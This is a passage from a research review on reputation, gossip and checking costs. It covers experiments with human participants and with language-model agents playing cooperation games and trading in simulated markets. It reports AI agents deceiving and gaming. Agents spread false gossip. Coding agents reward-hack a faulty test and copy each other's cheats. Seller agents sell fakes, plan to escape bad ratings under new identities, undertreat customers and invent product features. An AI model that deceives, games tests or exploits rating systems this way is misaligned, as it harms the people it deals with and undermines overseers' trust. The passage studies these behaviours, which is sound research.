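Many people report at their own expense and get nothing material in return, which contradicts the idea that people care only about money. It doesn't contradict Suzuki and Kimura's result, which is about what happens after agents repeatedly copy those that earn more. Rockenbach and Sadrieh's experiment, in which revealing five cards cost a participant 10 cents, didn't include that process. No later participant copied silence after seeing that it earned more, and no reporter was replaced by someone who had stayed silent.

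The same limit applies to checking. Duffy and colleagues observed how often students bought histories over about 30 periods, with fixed stakes and a fixed price. Their experiment can't show whether a market would settle at that rate of checking, or whether trustees would eventually notice how rarely anyone checked.

To test the evolutionary prediction, an experimenter could show participants what reporters and silent players had earned, and let newcomers choose whom to imitate. Even this might not overcome habits that people formed outside the laboratory. Kamei and Putterman cite the view that the feelings behind such habits evolved while people lived in small bands, where they were likely to deal again with anyone they warned or punished. So people may keep reporting long after the conditions that rewarded it have gone.

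An operator that notices how much reporting costs can turn it off for thousands of AI agents in one update. The kind of selection these experiments leave out could therefore act faster on AI agents than on people.

### Motives that an AI agent may lack

Several motives that seem to sustain human reporting have little to do with earnings. Kamei and Putterman asked participants how angry they were with their first partner and how obliged they felt to help the next person. They also cite research by Feinberg and colleagues, who found that people who witness antisocial behaviour feel bad and want to warn potential victims, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Brain studies suggest that people enjoy punishing someone who has treated them selfishly. On eBay, feedback may be a matter of courtesy, or what Resnick and Zeckhauser call a "quasi-civic duty". Gratitude towards a good seller or habit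 could also lead people to leave feedback.

A purchasing agent whose only goal is to get contracts translated cheaply has none of these reasons to leave a rating. Its operator could instruct it to report, or its training could make it behave as if it felt such obligations, but someone would have to arrange this and accept the cost. The agent being rated may also differ from people. If it is indifferent to disapproval, the private ratings in Lumeau and colleagues' experiment would not influence it.

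Checking depends less on such feelings when the checker's own money is at stake. In Duffy and colleagues' trust game, an agent that cared only about its earnings and would invest without seeing a history should have bought one whenever it expected more than about 6% of trustees to cheat. At the observed rate of cheating, it would have checked much more often than the students did. In Swakman and colleagues' helping game, the same agent would have had little reason to pay for second-order information, because it had nothing to gain from finding out which recipients deserved help.

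## Cooperation games played by language-model agents

Researchers have also put language models into these games as players. In each round, a program describes the situation to the model in words, the model replies with a choice, and the program calculates the payoffs. Experimenters can instruct the model to pursue only its own score, which removes most of the motives that seem to keep people reporting. They can also control exactly what information it receives about the other players.

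### Gossip that costs nothing

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had nine agents play 36 rounds of the donation game, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Each of the 36 possible pairs met only once, so no agent could repay another that had helped it. Each agent was the donor four times. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and told every agent to maximise its own long-run payoff.

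Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. In one version, the game then moves on. In the other, the recipient must publish a short message about the donor, which can range from praise to harsh criticism. Every later donor receives the whole log of messages before deciding whether to help. Neither publishing a message nor receiving the log reduces an agent's payoff. The table shows how often donors helped.

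| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

If the agents know which round is the last, a selfish donor has no reason to help in that round. That removes the reason to earn a good reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without a known end, gossip can make cooperation stable if agents give the next round at least *c*/*b* (here 20%) of the weight they give the current one. The instructions set the weight at 99%. Universal defection is also stable, so cooperation is possible in theory but not guaranteed.

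The last four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, follow this logic closely. They help when a reputation can benefit them and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini helps nearly everyone, even when doing so leaves it worse off.

The experiment doesn't show that selfish agents would choose to report, because it required recipients to do so. If sending a message lowered the sender's payoff, a recipient would be in the same position as Suzuki and Kimura's observers, who do better by staying silent. Zhu and colleagues did add a greedy agent that always defected and never gossiped, and the others helped it less and less. But this agent was both a first-order and a second-order free rider, so the result doesn't show whether the others would have punished an agent that cooperated but never gossiped.

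Free reports weren't always true. One Qwen3 agent that had just received help told the others that the donor had defected, and advised them not to help it. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when it had refused to help. Most groups coped with false reports. When two agents always defected, praised each other and smeared everyone else, they usually earned less than the rest, because the others compared the gossip with their own experience.

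When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents that 1 was positive. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full messages.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) made gossip voluntary. Their system, RepuNet, had 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some prosocial and some selfish in character. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in words, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip about the partner to others. Ren and colleagues mention no charge for any of these steps. They tested the system in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game, and measured cooperation over the last five rounds.

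| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip improved agents' results by only two to four percentage points over reputations based on their own encounters, about as much as results varied between runs. The agents could drop bad partners after dealing with them, so they hardly needed anyone else's reports. Agents that stopped reporting would do little harm in a group this small, but they could do more in a market where most encounters are between strangers.

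About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive, whereas Kamei and Putterman's human participants mostly reported defectors. Ren and colleagues treat this as a difference between language models and people, but it may simply be because about 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme, so there were few defectors to report.

### Histories that agents struggle to use

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation, using the same models and games for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. The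 scores below are averages over more than 50,000 decisions, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own history | 0.32 |
| Reputation, also showing the histories of earlier partners | 0.23 |
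| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In the two reputation versions, agents changed partners every round and saw up to three past rounds for free. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average, which is long enough in theory for full cooperation to be stable.

Agents that saw the fuller history scored slightly lower than agents that saw the simple one, although the gap is within the margin of error. The fuller history should have helped, because it separates justified refusals from selfish ones and reveals second-order free riders in Okada's sense, meaning agents that help cheats. In a separate test with the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing fewer past rounds tended to increase cooperation.

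One possible reason is that the agents couldn't agree on what a history meant. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the experiment gave them no way to agree on a norm. The agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in their written reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation. The messages in Zhu and colleagues' game contained a judgement as well as a fact, which may partly explain their much better results. But the experiments also differ in that Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models in one population and ran much shorter games.

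In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, models other than Gemini defected 50–100% of the time, so many agents had a bad record almost immediately. Other agents then refused to cooperate with recent defectors in 80–100% of cases. Agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Only first-round partners lack a history, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time, but it gives agents little reason to build a good reputation.

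An agent itself benefits from checking a record only if reading it leads to better decisions. An agent like these could spend resources on a longer history and gain nothing from it.

Mediation and contracts scored higher and require no record. A mediator plays on behalf of every agent that delegates to it and might, for example, cooperate only if all the players have delegated. A contract makes payments depend on what the players do. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. If a contract makes a defector pay 2 to a partner that cooperates, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3 and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is the best choice whatever the partner does.

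The experiment enforces these contracts automatically and for free. In a real market, someone has to establish whether a seller delivered rubbish and then collect the payment. Contracts would therefore move the cost of enforcement to a platform or a court, where it may be easier to fund.

Tewolde and colleagues also let successful models spread through the population under replicator dynamics. Scores rose to 0.99 or more under repeated play, mediation and contracts. They left out reputation because agents in the reputation games keep changing partners, so the results don't give a payoff for each pairing of models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether cooperation based on reputation would survive the same pressure, a question that comes from Suzuki and Kimura's model. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that their ranking applies to these particular versions of each mechanism, and that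 a better reputation system might do better.

### Language models as judges

If AI agents rate one another, their assessment rules matter as much as their willingness to report. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges in a three-player public goods game. They first worked out which rules best protect cooperation. Under all of the 128 most robust rules, a player should contribute when both other players have good reputations, and a player with a good reputation may withhold its contribution when exactly one of the others has a bad one.

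The second part matters because it removes the gain from free riding. Suppose each player can contribute 1, and the game doubles the contributions and splits them equally. If two good players contribute alongside one free rider, they end up with about 0.33 each and the free rider with 1.33. If the good players withhold, everyone gets 0.

Wei and colleagues then described 12 situations to the models, each specifying the player's reputation, the reputations of the other two players, and what the player did. They asked 50 times per situation whether the action deserved a good or a bad reputation. Given only the rules of the game, both models judged much as image scoring does, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals almost regardless of the other two players' reputations.

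One version of the prompt added a hint describing what the eight stable rules for two players have in common, and another explained that the goal was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding. With these hints, both models became more willing to approve of a refusal when the other two players were bad. When only one was bad, they still approved of a good player's refusal less than half the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that current language models are too forgiving to be reliable judges.

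These judges are lenient with agents that help cheats but harsh on agents that refuse to help them. An agent that checks its partners and turns down the bad ones would therefore risk its own good reputation, as it would under image scoring.

The test may exaggerate how lenient the models would be in a two-player game. Withholding a contribution from a group of three also hurts the good player in it, so a judge has a better reason to object. The models also had nothing at stake, since they weren't going to deal with anyone they judged.

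### Paying to sanction others

No agent in these experiments pays to keep others honest. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing second-order free riding. Seven agents running the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and a group that doesn't, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among its members.

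Members of the sanctioning group then get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on the others. Spending one token either gives another member one token or takes three away. Agents see what everyone contributed, paid and earned, but the names change every round, so nobody can build a reputation as a contributor or punisher. The instructions don't give the agents a goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less |
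|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which come from one run each. People in the original version of this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end about 93% had chosen the sanctioning group.

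Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define free riders as agents that contribute five tokens or fewer, so the last column counts *first-order* free riders. The share of agents that avoid the sanctioning group is a better but imperfect sign of second-order free riding, because an agent can join and never spend a token on sanctions, or stay out because it fears punishment rather than to save the tokens it would spend punishing others.

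The payoffs give a rough estimate of how much agents spent on punishment. Each token spent this way destroys four in total, one from the punisher and three from its target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. For each token spent on punishment, average payoffs therefore fall about four tokens below what contributions alone would produce. By this estimate, GPT-4o agents spent almost nothing on punishment. Agents running o3-mini at its medium setting contributed less to the pool but spent about one token each per round on punishing others, so a model can contribute less and still help enforce contributions.

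All of the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The agents that increasingly defected were more likely to justify their choices by saying they wanted to keep things simple. Such agents might also skip checking track records to keep things simple, although this game doesn't require them to check.

Paying to sanction is similar to paying to report, because in both cases the agent pays after the other has acted and benefits only if others behave better later. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, each extra token contributed to the pool returns about 0.23 tokens to every member. A punisher therefore recovers its token only if the punishment raises later contributions by more than about 4.4 tokens in total.

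An agent checks a partner's track record before the deal, so paying for the check can save it from a loss. A self-interested agent might therefore pay for checks even if it refuses to pay for sanctions.

Reasoning itself probably does not make models less cooperative. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Among the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, those without reasoning defected in single games as consistently as those with it. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' game cooperated when a reputation made cooperation worthwhile. If agents respond to incentives like this, they will probably pay for reports or sanctions only when doing so affects how others treat them.

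### How shirking might spread

In the evolutionary models, a strategy spreads because it earns more. Language-model agents may also copy what they see, without comparing payoffs. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with programming agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty.

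Agents in a team share a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. In most experiments, code that passes the tests automatically gets the label "accepted". When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

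Of 80 agents that each saw the work of six teammates, only one of whom had cheated, 61 cheated, even without a label. So these agents weren't simply following the majority, as the conformists in Henrich and Boyd's model do. They may have found the cheat persuasive because it worked, while all of the honest code failed the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

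Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially early on. With one cheat among six teammates, a single warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In the networks, cheating was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. The experimenter arranged all of these warnings, so the results show that warnings can work, but not that agents would volunteer them.

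Skipping a check differs from this kind of cheating in three ways. The cheating agents broke an explicit rule, while a buyer that doesn't look up a seller usually breaks none. They also had no honest way to pass the test, whereas a buyer that checks can still get a good deal. Most importantly, cheating leaves behind code that other agents can read and copy, while a skipped check normally leaves them no example to follow.

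Skipping checks could spread in a similar way if agents shared full logs of their work. An agent might read that a teammate had hired a translator without checking its track record and that the company had accepted the result. Vaid's findings suggest that some models would take this as permission to do the same, and skipping a check is easy to copy. But this is a guess, because no agent in these experiments had to decide whether to investigate a partner.

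### A price on reading

Reading a record doesn't reduce an agent's payoff in any of these studies. Zhu and colleagues give every donor the log, and Tewolde and colleagues include the histories in the description of the game. Vaid's agents have to open the shared file themselves, which uses one of the 20 tool calls they can make per task. The experiments therefore show what agents do with information they already have, but provide little evidence about whether they would accept a lower payoff to get it.

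A small change to the donation game with gossip would test this. Suppose one agent in nine always defects and donors can pay a fee to see the log. A donor would meet the defector in one of every eight encounters and save 1 by refusing to donate, so the log is worth about 0.125 per decision, assuming nobody penalises donors for helping a defector. A selfish donor should stop reading the log if the fee is higher than that. If everyone in the group cooperates, as the DeepSeek reasoning agents did, it should stop at any fee. Those agents followed their incentives so closely when the log was free that they might well stop reading it once there was a fee, and then nobody would be checking if a defector joined later.

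## Simulated markets with language-model buyers and sellers

A buyer that skips the check and picks a cheating seller bears the loss itself, as in the inspection game. Skipping the check also gives sellers less reason to be honest with other buyers.

Researchers have studied such markets by running language models and by solving equations. None of the studies charges buyers for reading a seller's record, but in one, buyers decide how many sellers to question before they buy.

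### How many sellers a buying agent contacts

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customer agents look for a meal among 300 restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, asks restaurants about prices and amenities, and pays for one of their offers. A meal that misses any requirement is worth nothing, so an agent that carelessly buys the wrong meal loses everything it paid. Asking another restaurant doesn't lower the agent's score.

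Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants the search returned, however many there were. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. Longer lists also led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All of the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave reply speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Contacting more restaurants didn't reliably lead to better choices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable restaurants clutter the agent's working memory and make a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

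These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the order of options still affects agents' choices in more recent work. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents strongly favour whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, counts a model's preferences only if the model overcomes the first-offer bias.

The restaurants had no ratings, so the experiment shows how agents search but not whether they check a seller's track record. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) includes track records. It asks models to choose between Amazon sellers and measures how often they pick the one with the best feedback, the highest rating, the most reviews or the lowest price. But the prompt gives the models all of this information, so they never have to decide whether to look for it. If agents settle for an early offer when there is no penalty for asking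 another question, they may well skip a record that takes an extra step to fetch.

### Buyers that watch prices instead of incentives

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) gave buyers a record and observed what they did with it. Their market resembles those for medical or legal services, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

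Four sellers and four buyers, all running GPT-5.1, interact for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer gains 10 if the treatment works and pays the price either way. A buyer that stays out of the market gets 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment. They can undertreat a buyer by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, and can charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

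In half of the markets, sellers keep the same label throughout, so buyers can recognise them. In the other half, the labels change every round. The program includes each buyer's own history in every prompt to that buyer, so buyers don't choose whether to consult it. They never learn how a seller treated anyone else. Some markets also make treatments verifiable, so sellers must charge for the treatment they actually provide.

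The table shows how often sellers undertreated big problems. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules.

| Market | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sellers | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognisable sellers | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Anonymous sellers, verifiable treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% |
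| Recognisable sellers, verifiable treatment | 36% | 99% | 100% |

Being recognisable made GPT-5.1 sellers somewhat more honest in one case and hardly affected them in the others. All the agents knew which round would be the last, and in theory a private reputation does not affect selfish sellers when the last round is known.

Making sellers recognisable seems to have an erratic effect on buyers' incomes. With selfish sellers, the four buyers together earned 160 over the 16 rounds when sellers were anonymous but only 55 when they were recognisable, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated goal, making them recognisable raised buyers' income from 103 to 184.

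These income figures are weak evidence about reputation. Selfish sellers gave every buyer the cheap treatment whether or not buyers could recognise them, so their behaviour can't explain the income gap of 105. The published averages imply that about 69% of the buyers these sellers treated had small problems in the anonymous markets, compared with about 47% in the markets where buyers could recognise sellers, although each buyer was supposed to have an even chance of a small or big problem. The undertreatment rates are more reliable because they count only big problems.

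Verifiability should have helped, because it lets a buyer tell from the prices which treatment a seller would rather provide. If the cheap treatment sells for 3 and the expensive one for 7, the seller earns 1 on either and has no reason to lie. The buyer then gains 5 on average.

GPT-5.1 buyers didn't reason this way and chose sellers with low prices. In the verifiable markets with anonymous sellers and no stated goal, the sellers that attracted buyers asked about 2.7 for the cheap treatment and 5.5 for the expensive one, so they earned 0.7 on the first and lost 0.5 on the second. The buyers' preference for low prices had made it unprofitable to treat big problems honestly.

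A low price can partly replace a check. A buyer that pays 2.7 and gets the cheap treatment every time gains 2.3 on average, which is better than staying out but less than half of what it could gain from an honest seller charging 3 and 7. Buyers also concentrated on the same seller. In most of the GPT-5.1 markets, a seller with any customers had about three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 in the experiment with people.

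A record helps a buyer choose a seller only if some sellers are better than others. All four sellers in each market ran the same model with the same instructions, and in the markets in the table nearly all of them cheated. A buyer that studied its history would mainly have learned to demand lower prices or leave. The sellers' instructions mattered much more than their records. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care about fairness or about the joint payoff, undertreatment fell to between 2% and 6% in the markets without verifiability.

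### Do sellers build a good record and then spend it?

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make track records public in the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds at fixed prices. Only the seller knows whether a product is good until the buyer receives it.

| What the seller delivers | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
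|---|---|---|
| A good product, honestly described | 4 | 4 |
| A poor product, honestly described | 1 | 1 |
| A poor product sold as a good one | 6 | −4 |

Buyers rate each purchase with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the program later displays each seller's totals next to its products. Buyers therefore receive the record for free and without asking. They can still ignore it, and in effect they did, because they had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so in every run. As a result, no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating.

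According to the equations that Lei and colleagues derive, sellers should then cheat every time. In the runs with GPT-4o, about 46 of the 357 products they sold were fakes, or 13%. The number of fakes is uncertain, because other sets of runs without guarantees averaged anywhere from 7 to 132.

Buying everything was a tolerable strategy at this rate of cheating. About 17% of the products sold as good were fakes, so buyers gained 2.6 on average from such a purchase. A perfect check would have let them avoid the fakes and raised this average to 3.3, so it was worth at most 0.7 per purchase.

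Lei and colleagues interviewed sellers in every round to find out whether they planned to exploit the rating system, and kept the questions out of the sellers' memory. When asked to imagine that the current round was the last, all sellers chose to deliver poor products. In 63% of the interviews, sellers said they would take a new identity if they had many bad ratings. In 23%, they were willing to cut prices to build a reputation quickly, possibly to exploit it later. Sellers did restart with a clean record about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller. Their written reasoning about fakes involved deception more often in the last three rounds.

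This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise the opportunity, but not that sellers built good records in order to exploit them later. The question about the final round mentioned maximising profit, which was already the sellers' only goal. Sellers couldn't set their own prices, so the question about cutting prices was hypothetical. A good record also had no value in this market, because sellers with bad records sold just as much.

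### Guarantees in place of a check

In a second version of the market, a seller can guarantee a product by staking 8 on its claim that the product is good. A buyer that receives a poor product can pay 1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with 6 − 8 = −2 instead of 6. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than the honest profit of 4 once *p* exceeds 1/4. Challenging is worthwhile if a buyer thinks the chance of fraud is above 1/8. In this market, buyers learn the quality on delivery, so challenging a false claim always earns them 8 − 1 = 7.

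Such a guarantee simplifies checking, because the buyer only has to look for the guarantee instead of reviewing the seller's whole history. It also gives a selfish buyer a reason to report problems, because a successful challenge earns more than it costs, while a bad rating earns nothing. As with the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested, the program does the enforcement for free.

With guarantees available, the average number of fakes fell from 46 to 14 per run. Buyers' total gains rose from 776 to 1,485 and sellers' profits from 1,234 to 1,625. Lei and colleagues also sent sellers messages about financial pressure:

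| Message to sellers | Fakes, ratings only | Fakes, ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Rising platform fees | 7.4 | 0 |
| Urgent debts | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Guarantees made little difference when the message was about a price war. Each figure is an average over only five runs.

The guarantees were voluntary, and buyers bought every product whether or not it had one. A seller could therefore have sold unguaranteed fakes and kept the full profit of 6, so the improvement probably came from how GPT-4o responded to the new rules. Sellers that pursued profit more consistently might not respond the same way.

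According to the equations, guarantees deter such sellers if buyers refuse products that are advertised as good but have no guarantee. Checking for a guarantee is easier than reading a seller's history, but an agent that takes the first offer without looking would skip that check too.

### When the platform acts on the record

A platform can also check sellers' records for all buyers and show bad sellers to fewer of them. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, test a penalty of this kind on language models that write product listings. The models often invent selling points, such as waterproofing. Under competitive pressure, they made up 63–80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest.

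Buyers can't easily detect invented features from the listing. Four language models acting as buyers, with no track records to consult, each saw an honest listing and a version with invented features. All four preferred the false version at least 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at least 95% of the time.

The platform in this system doesn't know which claims are true and sees only complaints. It lowers a seller's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 to 1, by

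*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

where *D* is the share of buyers that complain and *c* sets the overall severity. About 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the platform ignores complaints up to a threshold *τ* of 7.5%. Beyond that, *λ* is about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much reputation as a seller at the bottom. Yang and colleagues include this factor because they assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and complain about them less often. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without a threshold.

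Only the sellers in this market are language models. Equations determine complaints, reputations and sales, so no buyer decides whether to check a seller's reputation or to complain.

Losing sales barely changed what the merchants wrote. They cut back on invented features only when the system also added a short note after their rating fell, telling them to reconsider their recent changes. When the note stayed in memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect.

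The evolutionary models assume that cheating declines when it no longer benefits the cheater. A language model may not learn on its own within a few rounds that cheating has stopped benefiting it, although an operator comparing the earnings of several merchants might.

This arrangement makes checking by individual buyers less important, but it still relies on their complaints. If only 7.5% of misled buyers complained, even a seller that invented everything would stay within the threshold and face no penalty. Buying agents that never complain could bring a market's complaint rate that low. The platform could lower the threshold if mistaken complaints also became rarer, but it would then have fewer complaints to judge from.

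### Reputations that an agent can cash in

A track record has less effect if a seller can abandon it and return under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this problem with equations and numerical solutions, without running any language models.

In the model, the amount of business an agent gets depends on its rating and on how much evidence supports that rating. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of business. A dishonest one takes a larger share *θ* of its customers' money at once, then must continue with a damaged record or a new identity. A better record brings more business, which increases both the amount the agent could steal and the future fees it would lose by stealing.

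If records change slowly, temptation grows with reputation when

*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the weight the agent gives the next period relative to the current one. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. In the main numerical example, *f* is 0.06 and *θ* is 0.7. With *β* at 0.9, a lifetime of fees is worth 0.6 per unit of business, less than the agent could steal at once. With *β* at 0.95, it is worth 1.2, and a better record strengthens the reason to stay honest. The switch comes at about 0.91. *β* is lower for agents whose customers arrive rarely, so a good record restrains them less.

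A stake can make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose that *β* is 0.9 and the agent must put up 30% of the value of its business, which it loses if it cheats. Stealing then brings in 0.4 instead of 0.7. If tying up the stake costs 2% of its value per period, honest income falls from 0.06 to 0.054 per period, and its lifetime value is 0.54. The model assumes that the system always catches a cheat and takes its stake.

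In this model, a cheat usually does worse by starting again under a new name than by keeping its old one. A new identity begins with almost no rating and no history, while a cheat that keeps its name also keeps much of the history that attracts customers. In the numerical solutions, cheating is generally the best choice in fewer situations if cheats have to start again. New identities become dangerous when they are easy to create and can quickly attract business.

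How quickly new sellers attract business depends on whether buyers check track records, because a buyer that doesn't check treats a newcomer like an established seller. Gatta and colleagues represent buyers by a formula in which demand rises as the seller's record improves, as if every buyer saw the record without effort and acted on it.

A rough extension of the example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that *β* is 0.95, a top-rated agent handles one unit of business per period, and a new identity costs 0.05, as in the numerical example. Now let a share *x* of all business go to sellers regardless of their record. An agent that cheats and then keeps cheating under new names gets 0.65 in the first period and 0.7*x* − 0.05 in each later one. In total this is worth

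0.65 + 19 × (0.7*x* − 0.05)

where 19 is the combined weight of all later periods. Staying honest is worth 1.2, ignoring the cost of doing good work. Serial cheating therefore pays better once *x* exceeds about 11%.

The threshold is so low because a cheat takes almost 12 times the honest fee from each customer, so it can profit even with a small share of the market. The threshold would be higher if new identities were expensive or sellers had to post a stake. The calculation also keeps *x* fixed, but buyers that lost money to newcomers would have a reason to start checking.

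## What a check costs an AI agent, and who can see it was made

Most of the models treat the cost of checking as a single number and assume that agents copy one another's habits one at a time. For AI agents, the cost has several parts, and companies now publish prices for some of them. Developers and operators also set AI agents' habits, often for many agents at once.

### The parts of a check

An agent can look up a track record without paying a transaction fee if it directly calls the lookup functions in Ethereum's specification of ERC-8004, because they read the blockchain without changing it. Filing a rating does change the blockchain, so it incurs a fee. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found a median fee of between 0.3 and 5.5 cents per rating, depending on the network.

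Many other records belong to companies. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes the agent identity systems of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as proprietary and their directories as siloed. It is still unclear how an agent could carry its reputation between platforms, so a buyer on one may be unable to see a seller's history on another, even for a fee. Other sites give programs access if they pay. According to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, websites on Cloudflare's network send bots the message "Payment Required" more than a billion times a day. The x402 protocol lets an agent respond with a small digital payment.

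The cost of processing these payments sets a minimum price for a paid lookup. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, a service that processes payments for sellers, handles 1,000 transactions a month for free and then charges 0.1 cents for each one. It can also settle thousands of payments in a single transaction, so a busy rating service might pay almost nothing per lookup. CryptoSlate's *AI agents can now pay APIs with USDC in 200 ms* uses prices of 0.1 to 1 cent per request, but these are illustrative, not measured.

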